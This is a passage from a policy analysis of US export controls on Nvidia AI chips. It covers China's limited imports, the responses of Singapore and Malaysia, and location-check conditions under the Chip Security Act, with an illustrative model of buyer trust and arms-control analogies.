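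The H200 went through a similar cycle. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), a Reuters report, says that Beijing had not yet approved any purchases and that officials had held emergency meetings about them. One proposal would have made companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

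Press reports in January 2026 described a Chinese approval of H200 purchases, but large imports did not follow. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries a Reuters investigation from November, cites a July report that officials had told leading companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. Beijing wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running models after training). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, while 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong.

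Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. According to one of Reuters' sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. It is unclear how many of these Beijing will let in.

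Beijing was already holding back licensed Hopper chips when Nvidia decided in November to stop shipping them, so Nvidia's decision cannot explain the stockpile. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays an interview in which CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused to accept H200s by then. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales that quarter show some real business, but they do not prove that the chips reached Chinese data centres.

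Almost everything known about these purchases comes from unnamed people speaking to journalists. The Chinese ministries did not respond to Reuters, so outsiders have to infer the policy from what crossed the border.

### Beijing's reaction to the November 2026 rule

When the United States restricted remote access in November 2026, Beijing protested that its companies would lose access to American chips. Fifteen months earlier, it had told them to avoid some of those chips. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule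 "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Neither ministry mentions location checks or backdoors in these reports.

The buyers' complaint was simpler. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as Indian Express reports.

Beijing's two positions are compatible if it worries mainly about chips inside China. Shutting down a rented server in Malaysia could interrupt a Chinese company's work, but it would not disable a power station or a ministry. However, a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips abroad puts its data and models on hardware that American officials could inspect far more easily than a chip in Shanghai. If Beijing feared American surveillance above all, it would have had good reason to welcome an end to such rentals.

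### Three explanations for China's reluctance

China may be limiting chip imports because it fears surveillance or shutdown, wants customers for its own chipmakers, or wants concessions from Washington in return for buying. Each motive would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| Observation | Explanation it would support | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators publish a flaw, or admit chips that pass an inspection | Fear | The July 2025 notice described no technical finding |
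| Limits are strictest for sensitive users | Fear | Guidance on the H20 was strongest for government and security work |
| Limits are strictest where Chinese chips can do the job | Support for chipmakers | Reported preference for Chinese chips in inference, and the proposal to bundle purchases |
| Imports rise after an American concession | Bargaining | Washington allowed the H200, but Beijing admitted few |

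Support for Chinese chipmakers best explains Beijing's decisions on Nvidia chips. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation, so a backdoor in one would be a reason to worry about the other. Yet Beijing reportedly told companies to stop buying the H20 and later let them buy limited numbers of the H200, which is about six times as powerful and which Chinese chips have yet to match. Beijing seems to have been more willing to allow the chip that was harder to replace. Geopolitechs also reports that Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had said selling the H20 could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Chinese officials who wanted Huawei to grow could take this as a reason to discourage H20 purchases.

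The preference for Chinese chips in inference could reflect industrial policy, security concerns or both. It would help Chinese chipmakers, whose products are better suited to running models than to training them. But a remote shutdown would also do more immediate damage to inference, which serves the public every day, than to a training run, which the company could restart on other chips.

The security fear is probably genuine for some uses. On July 21, 2025, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested domestic ones for key confidential posts. A government does not need proof of a backdoor to keep foreign chips out of such posts. The fear does not explain well why commercial companies should get 10,000 H200s each but not 100,000.

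Bargaining explains the timing of China's statements better than it explains China's purchases. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the Commerce Ministry issued its November threat days before Xi Jinping was due to host Trump, and the trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January. But when Washington made a large concession by allowing H200 sales to China, Beijing still let in few of the chips. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips or some other concession. A rise in import approvals soon after a specific American offer would support this explanation, provided that what Chinese chipmakers could supply had not changed.

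Another motive applies across all three. Reuters attributes Beijing's caution to reluctance to rely more on American technology. Even a chip with no hidden functions leaves its owner dependent on the seller for repairs and for the next generation of chips. After Washington's reversals over the H20 and Nvidia's unexplained halt to Hopper shipments, a Chinese buyer could conclude that American supply is unreliable without believing the claims about backdoors. A safer or more transparent location check would not change that conclusion.

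Nvidia could test Beijing's motives for limiting imports by offering the H200 with firmware that Chinese experts had inspected and with no way to report its location. If Beijing then allowed large imports, its main concern was probably surveillance. If it kept the same quotas, it was more likely concerned about dependence on American chips or industrial policy. Such a test is unlikely because American policy is moving towards more reporting.

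### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore responded cooperatively to the November rule. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* quotes him as saying of the chips in local data centres, "We know exactly how they are deployed".

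Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against businesses that use the country to evade those controls or that break its own laws. This lets Singapore accept American inspectors without taking on responsibility for American policy. It had already worked with American officials on the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed, whereas India refused surprise inspections of its Cray supercomputer in the 1980s because they would infringe its sovereignty.

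The offer covers fewer chips than the trade figures suggest. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but statistics from 2025 show only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong said the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. American inspections of data centres in Singapore would not cover those chips.

Singapore was also on the list of countries that need licences, despite its cooperation. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on November 17, and they agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" for users in Singapore. Their published statement does not seem to include any test that a Singaporean company could pass to get that access.

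### Malaysia asks for a list

Malaysia at first played down the Megaspeed affair. On November 10, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared any company and was checking whether chips had been re-exported, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

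Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply" after the new American rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Malaysia also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies on the US blacklist. However, it said that only two of the three supposedly Malaysian companies on the list were Malaysian, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

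Complying will be difficult because the government knows little about the chips. Malaysia requires a permit to re-export them but no licence to import them, and data centres do not have to disclose their users. On December 1 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had already asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs could record the equipment and notice if it left the country.

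Johari's request suggests that Malaysia might welcome a condition giving its customs authority access to any registry of the chips in the country. The location checks would then also help Malaysia enforce its own permit rule. If BIS or Nvidia kept a registry of every chip in Malaysia and did not share it, they would know more about the country's data centres than Malaysia did. Singapore's authorities made a similar complaint on November 12, saying they had received "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

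Malaysia's data-centre industry is more exposed than its economy as a whole. The bank CIMB estimated that economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed. That is small for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week the scandal broke.

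### What else could these buyers do?

Southeast Asian buyers can rent from an American cloud company, buy weaker chips, look for a Chinese supplier or wait for a licence. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that firms renting from American providers will be less affected. The rule is harder on telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. He expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links, and says lenders will wait if a company cannot say when its chips will arrive.

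Renting computing power from an American company requires less paperwork than buying chips, but it gives the buyer less control because the provider owns the hardware and can end the service. A national AI project that rented to avoid the licence rules would therefore depend more on the United States than if it had bought chips with a location check.

Chinese chips are a weak alternative for now because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. Nvidia also has plenty of other customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rules would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. If she is right, a Malaysian company that refuses Nvidia's terms would lose its chips to another buyer.

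Acceptance under these circumstances is only weak evidence of trust. The same applies to G42 and Humain, which accepted American security and reporting requirements to get chips that no other supplier could match in quantity and quality.

### Whose opinion of tracking?

American chip companies often predict how foreign buyers will react to built-in controls. Nvidia, for example, warned in its blog post that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Nvidia may be right, but it would bear much of the cost of such controls, and its warning is specifically about kill switches. The complaints reported from Malaysia and Singapore in November and December 2026 were much more about delays, uncertainty and missing information than about tracking.

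Neither country's reaction shows what governments in India, Europe or the Gulf think, because those governments have different relations with Washington, and some have more alternatives or stricter data laws. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, raises practical questions about Fleet Intelligence for European cloud companies, but these are not objections from a European government.

Data-localization laws, which restrict sending certain data abroad, could become an obstacle to location checks. A simple check sends little more than a chip's identity and a signed reply, but Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia more data, so it is more likely to conflict with these laws. The Chip Security Act's sponsors anticipated the problem when they told Commerce to explain how checks would work in countries with such laws. China has come closest to raising the issue officially, by citing its Data Security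 Law when it summoned Nvidia.

The largest gap in the evidence is what governments say privately. Any officials in Kuala Lumpur who suspect that location checks will later be used to restrict access to chips have little reason to say so while their companies are applying for licences. Beijing's promotion of Huawei gives Chinese officials a similar reason not to admit it if they are relaxed about backdoors. Contracts might reveal more than speeches. If buyers began to insist on the right to refuse firmware updates, or paid more for chips that did not send data to an American company, that would show how much the conditions worried them.

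## Whether buyers can trust the conditions

Even if a company that builds a data centre around American chips meets every condition, the US government may refuse the next shipment, or add new requirements after the company has borrowed money and signed up customers.

### The buyer's decision

Let V be the value of the chips to the buyer if the terms stay as agreed, and A the value of its best alternative, such as renting from an American cloud company or buying weaker chips. Let r be the probability that the seller cuts off a buyer that has complied, or imposes harsher terms on it, and C the buyer's loss if that happens. (The seller here means both Nvidia and the US government, because either can stop the supply.) The buyer accepts when

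V − r × C > A

or, rearranged, when r is below (V − A) / C.

Suppose V = 100, A = 60 and C = 150. C can exceed V because a buyer that loses its supply may also lose its customers and still owe money on the building. The buyer accepts only if r is below 40 / 150, or about 0.27. That is a risk of about 7 percent a year over four years of use.

The threshold moves a lot if the other numbers change. These are also invented:

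| Situation | V | A | C | Highest acceptable r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 150 | 0.27 |
| Poor alternatives | 100 | 10 | 150 | 0.60 |
| Good rival chips | 100 | 85 | 150 | 0.10 |
| Delivered chips keep working after a cut-off | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0.67 |

A buyer with poor alternatives would sign even if it thought a cut-off more likely than not. The last row shows why the seller's control over chips it has already delivered matters. If a chip only reports its location, it keeps working after a dispute, and the buyer mainly loses future shipments and repairs. An operating licence would let the seller stop the chip as well, which could raise C back to 150.

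Buyers' alternatives may also improve. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and marketed them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the rules. He fears a repeat with AI chips, and says that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's older estimate of Huawei's output, 200,000 a year, is far lower and probably out of date, unless the two figures count different products. But Huawei's sales inside China do not show that a data centre in Malaysia could get its chips. The former congressman is also campaigning against the Chip Security Act, but his satellite example does show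 that freedom from American conditions can be a selling point.

### Why a clean record may not be enough

A location check gives the seller evidence about the buyer's conduct, but it gives the buyer no evidence about r, which depends on what the seller later decides.

A record of passed checks could still prevent some cut-offs, namely those that result from mistaken suspicion. Suppose a buyer puts the risk of a mistaken cut-off at 0.05 and the risk of a political one at 0.30, for a total of 0.35. Perfect checks would remove the 0.05, but the remaining 0.30 would still be above the threshold of 0.27. Imperfect checks could increase the risk of a mistaken cut-off if officials treated a network fault as a sign of smuggling.

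The political part of r can change quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with buyers, and a cloud company can't prevent this even if its chips answer every ping. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes how much goodwill Nvidia has lost in Washington since Huang resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. Within weeks of the resignation, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and congressional leaders had cleared three bills to tighten the rules.

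### Sharing or control?

The hopeful view is that conditions are a step towards sharing computing power more widely, because they replace suspicion with evidence, permit larger sales, and lead to verification tools that countries could use in later AI agreements. The suspicious view is that they are a form of permanent control, because they bind only one side and the seller can extend or revoke them at will.

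Sources that support wider chip exports often also support control over the chips after they are sold. Kit Conklin, arguing for "trusted trade" in an Atlantic Council article, says American companies could export more "without losing visibility or control over where those chips end up". O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow continued sales to third countries, and in the same sentence mention deactivating chips found where they shouldn't be.

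The claim about evidence holds up well for where a chip is, but not for who uses the chip. The evidence also helps a buyer only if officials act on it, which the Chip Security Act would not require them to do.

There is no example yet of checks leading to larger sales. The new licence requirements of November 2026 give buyers little encouragement, but they aren't a fair test of the idea because Nvidia's tracking requirement was new and nobody had built up a record under it.

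Avellar and Grunewald think countries may later need agreements to coordinate safety measures as AI becomes more capable, and that export enforcement is a chance to test the tools on a narrower problem first. According to O'Gara and colleagues, such tools could matter because developers who suspect their rivals of ignoring the rules have a reason to race ahead, and reliable proof of compliance would ease that pressure.

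Export checks could show how often chips fail to respond, how owners try to cheat and what a landmark network costs. They would provide much less experience of mutual verification, because the United States would check other countries' chips without having its own checked. A rival government is unlikely to join a system in which an American agency holds all the records.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose an approach that comes closer to what a rival might accept. They survey ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed, and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the most effort spent on the most critical chips, and propose neutral verification authorities that would work across borders, even between geopolitical competitors. These checks would address a buyer's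 fear of hidden functions, which a location check does not. The paper sets out a research direction, though, and a buyer cannot hire such an authority today.

The conditions are one-sided, but that alone doesn't make them a bad deal. Borrowers let a bank inspect their accounts without inspecting the bank's because the loan contract limits when the bank can demand its money back. Buyers of American chips usually have no such protection.

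The worry that the seller will extend the conditions has more support. O'Gara and colleagues treat flexibility as a design goal because nobody can foresee every policy use for these mechanisms, and they want governments to have tools they can choose to use later. They also suggest that a company could use monitoring commercially, to keep its markets for cheaper and more expensive chips separate. Some customers connect large numbers of cheaper gaming chips to train AI models, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service, and monitoring could stop this. A buyer that agreed to monitoring for American security might later find that it also protected Nvidia's prices.

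Washington can revoke its permission, but it could refuse future licences long before anyone proposed checking a chip's location. The checks would let BIS act against one company instead of a whole country, which would help an honest operator near a smuggler. They would also make it easier to put pressure on a particular company in an unrelated dispute.

The record so far fits the suspicious reading somewhat better, since buyers' duties have grown and no restrictions have been loosened in return. But "permanent" overstates the seller's control, which lasts only as long as the buyer needs the next generation of chips and cannot get them elsewhere. The same daily ping could be part of either kind of arrangement, depending on what the seller has promised and how hard that promise would be to break.

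### When proof of compliance reveals other secrets

Even a seller with good intentions may ask for more information than a buyer can safely give. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. The rarity of such agreements is puzzling at first, because arms races are expensive and a state could prove that it wasn't arming by letting the other side look.

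In their model, one state might arm and another wants assurance that it will not. If monitoring is unlikely to catch cheating, the first state has a reason to cheat, so a deal needs some minimum chance of detection. But inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few supplies it has. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when

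minimum openness needed for proof ≤ maximum openness that is safe

If the monitoring state needs a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation, but the other state can safely open up only enough to give it a 50 percent chance, no amount of monitoring will satisfy both. If 30 percent were enough, any chance from 30 to 50 percent would satisfy both. The model implies that the two sides could always find an agreement if monitoring revealed only whether the other state was complying. They can fail to agree because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise not to misuse what it learns. The buyer of a chip has a similar problem when it estimates r.

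Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Iraq had no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it did.

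Negotiators did better with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided it could not accept them on its own territory either. A later proposal limited intrusive inspection to a single production plant, where a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

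These cases come from rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But Malaysia is not preparing for a conflict with the United States, and a Malaysian company has more reason to fear losing trade secrets or bargaining power. The argument applies most directly to China and to governments that run military and commercial work in the same data centres.

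For a data centre, the severity of the trade-off depends on what the seller wants to prove:

| Claim to prove | What the buyer has to show | What else this could reveal | Trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip is outside China | Timed replies | A rough distance from a landmark | Mild |
| The chip is in the licensed building | An inspection, or replies to a landmark next door | The site's layout, security and total capacity | Moderate |
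| The chip does no military work | Customer records and workload reports | Customers, models and government projects | Severe at sensitive sites |

A ping that places a chip within 750 km of Singapore gives an American agency very little information it could misuse. The accompanying register is more revealing, because it may list a street address and a user for every chip. Together, the entries for one country would show where its AI computing power is, including any that its government uses. A defence ministry might reasonably want to keep its own data centres off the register, although the locations of commercial ones are rarely secret because the buildings are large and need a heavy power supply.

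The missile sensor suggests a partial solution. Whoever runs the landmark could report only that a chip passed, then delete the measured time. The register could list sensitive sites by country, without addresses. Some governments would still refuse, but as the case of Iraq shows, refusal doesn't prove guilt. BIS could respond by setting a low limit on the number of chips instead of making an accusation.

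### The nuclear precedent

The best-known bargain of this kind concerns nuclear power. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why it needed intrusive inspections. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so finding the plant by satellite does not show what it is for. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) therefore bans most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them produce material that could be used in one, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can verify that the use is peaceful. It also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate trade in the necessary equipment.

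In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to steal industrial secrets, a concern that a chip buyer would recognise. But they also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave them less reason to attack. The nearest equivalent benefit for Malaysia would be that proof of its companies' conduct made country-wide restrictions less likely.

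Three features of the nuclear bargain are missing from the sale of AI chips. An international agency carries out the inspections, rather than the seller's own officials. The NPT states in advance what a compliant country may do. It also binds sellers as well as buyers, at least on paper. But it does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor, and its obligations are unequal because the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that historians disagree about whether other countries won real concessions for joining or gave in to pressure from the superpowers.

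AI may also be harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector learns little beyond the nuclear programme. AI has the same problem but is likely to be used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect attempts to limit military AI to fail.

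That prediction is a bigger problem for conditions on how a buyer uses a chip than for conditions on where the chip is, because checking whether a chip is in Penang or Shenzhen doesn't require reading a company's code. The chips are also a small and distinct group. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a register could leave out almost the whole electronics industry. The main disadvantage compared with a reactor is that a chip is small enough to carry in a suitcase.

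### Terms that would bind the seller

To convince a buyer that r is low, a seller has to limit its own freedom. Good terms would address each way a compliant buyer can lose out.

Political reversals are the hardest to prevent. Published criteria would help, because a buyer could compare a refusal with the stated test. A rule for relaxing the conditions would go further by setting in advance what a buyer gains from good conduct, such as a doubled order limit after two years of passed checks. India's Cray agreement promised only consultation, so India had no specific commitment to cite when the next sale stalled.

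Because findings can be mistaken, buyers need notice and a way to appeal. The buyer should learn which chips failed and have time to look for an innocent cause, such as a broken cable. Someone other than the official who made the finding should hear the appeal, so that the buyer isn't asking the same office to admit its own error.

A contract could stop the conditions from expanding after the sale. It could list what data the software may collect, who may see it and when they must delete it. It could also require the buyer's consent before anyone adds a new function to a chip, except for security fixes. The conditions could also have an end date. The 1987 missile treaty ended its inspections after a set period and left the two sides to rely on their own intelligence, partly to limit how much each could learn about the other's forces. A location check could similarly end once a chip's performance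 falls below the level that needs an export licence.

A dishonest operator of a landmark server could invent a result, so it matters who controls the servers. Suppose BIS, the Malaysian government and an independent body each run one landmark near enough to rule out China, and a chip passes if at least two of them report a fast enough reply. The other two would outvote Malaysia if it falsely reported a pass for a smuggled chip, or BIS if it falsely reported a failure. It would take two dishonest operators to change the result, so the choice of the independent body is important. Sharing control resembles the proposals for rules inside the chip that several parties must approve, but it needs no new hardware. Coe and Vaynman also suggest third-party monitors for arms control, and warn that they work only if both sides trust them.

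The checks could be reciprocal without Malaysia inspecting data centres in Texas. American-owned data centres in Malaysia could face the same checks as Malaysian-owned ones. BIS could share the register with Malaysia's customs service, and Malaysia could audit who had looked at its companies' data. An agreement with China would need more, probably including checks on some chips inside the United States.

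Political uncertainty may make both sides more willing to put such terms in writing. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries more likely, because states that had relied on informal understandings adopt lightly monitored agreements as a hedge. She writes about military rivals, but a buyer that depends on good relations with the current American administration has a similar reason to want a written contract before the next one takes office.

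### How many of these terms are in the Act?

The House Rules Committee's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act contains parts of several terms but none in full.

| Term | What the text offers a buyer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Public rules on the required mechanisms | No test for approving a licence |
| Relaxation rule | Recommendations to Congress on more flexible controls | Nobody has to adopt them |
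| Notice and appeal | Time to repair a mechanism before a failure is reportable | No appeal |
| Limits on data | Public comment on how to share information securely | No limit on what the register may hold or for how long |
| Limits on functions | No instruction to require a kill switch | No ban on one |
| Neutral landmarks | A "trusted" landmark server | Who runs it |
| Reciprocity | None | Chips in the United States are exempt |

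Buyers are better protected against later requirements than they may appear. Like the basic requirement, any enhanced mechanism would apply only to exported or transferred chips, so a chip that stayed put would seem to be exempt from functions that Commerce later required under this part of the Act. Nvidia could still add such a function through a firmware update.

Buyers' appeal rights are weaker than the table suggests. The text incorporates a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary administrative procedure law, including the usual route to court review. A foreign buyer that thought BIS had treated it unfairly would have few ways to challenge the decision. Another incorporated section protects companies' information from public disclosure, which helps protect trade secrets but does not address a buyer's worries about the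 US government itself.

The text also directs Commerce to develop incentives for chip companies to build the mechanisms into their products. Buyers of those products get no equivalent promise. The list of people Commerce must consult does not name foreign governments, although it is broad enough to include them.

Commerce could fill most of these gaps through regulations. It could name an independent landmark operator, set a deadline for deleting data and create an internal appeal. But a later Secretary could remove these protections by changing the regulations, so buyers would probably trust them less than a promise in the Act.

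### Two invented contracts

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company can choose between two contracts for the same 5,000 chips, both with daily location checks:

| | Strict contract | Generous contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks | BIS runs them all | Two of three operators must agree |
| Failed check | Immediate suspension of supply and repairs | 14 days to explain, while new shipments wait |
| Data | Whatever BIS requests | Pass or fail, deleted after a year |
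| New functions | Buyer must install every update | Buyer's consent, except for security fixes |
| Future orders | At the discretion of BIS | Limit doubles after two years of passed checks |
| Disputes | BIS reviews its own decision | An independent panel decides within 30 days |
| End of checks | None | When the chip no longer needs an export licence |

The buyer might estimate its risks like this, assuming that no more than one of them happens:

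| Risk to a compliant buyer | Strict contract | Generous contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken finding | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Harsher duties | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Political cut-off | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Total r | 0.38 | 0.20 |

With V = 100 and C = 150, the strict contract is worth 100 − 57 = 43 to the buyer, and the generous one is worth 100 − 30 = 70. The buyer's best alternative is worth 60, so it would reject the strict contract and accept the generous one. Political risk remains the largest item even under the generous contract, because no contract with a chip company or an agency can stop Congress from changing the law.

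The generous contract keeps the most important safeguard against smuggling. The chips face the same daily challenge, and new shipments stop as soon as one fails. The 14 days give a smuggler some extra time, but if that raised the probability of diversion from 0.05 to 0.06, it would still be below the illustrative threshold of 0.1 at which the United States would refuse the sale.

A buyer with A = 10 would accept either contract. Washington could therefore impose the strict one on many buyers today, while they have few alternatives. This would save it some trouble now but give those buyers more reason to leave once rival chips improved.

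### Does the seller need a free hand?

Officials have a serious objection to all of this. Suppose an informant tells BIS that a data centre with a perfect record is training a model for a Chinese weapons laboratory. BIS could not wait 14 days or show the informant's report to the company. A smuggler willing to wait could also use published criteria to work out exactly how long to follow the rules. And AI is changing fast enough that a number of chips that seems harmless in 2027 could look dangerous in 2029, even if no buyer had done anything wrong.

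These are good reasons for an emergency power, but an unlimited one would undo the rest of the contract. Suppose BIS could suspend the generous contract whenever it saw a threat to national security, without giving reasons. The buyer might raise its estimate of r from 0.20 to 0.28. The contract would then be worth 58, and the buyer would go elsewhere.

A narrower power could cover most real emergencies. BIS could stop new shipments at once for up to 90 days. A reviewer with a security clearance would examine the secret evidence, without showing it to the buyer, and decide whether the suspension should continue. BIS could stop chips already in the data centre only if they had a lock and the reviewer agreed that they were part of the threat. If this power raised r only to 0.23, the contract would be worth 65.5 and the buyer would still accept it.

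The danger that better AI makes every chip more harmful needs a different remedy, because no reviewer could find fault with the buyer. The contract could let the seller tighten the terms for everyone but require it to compensate buyers. If the seller paid 50 to a buyer it cut off without fault, C would fall from 150 to 100 and the highest acceptable r would rise from 0.27 to 0.40. However, Congress probably would not agree to compensate a foreign data centre for a national security decision, and Nvidia would want to raise its prices to cover the risk.

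The two sides' demands are hardest to reconcile on sales to China. American officials can verify so little there after delivery that they have the most reason to want wide discretion. Chinese buyers saw the US government reverse its decision on the H20 within months, which gives them the most reason to refuse it. Any contract both would sign would probably be small and short-term, with payment on delivery and few promises about the next order.
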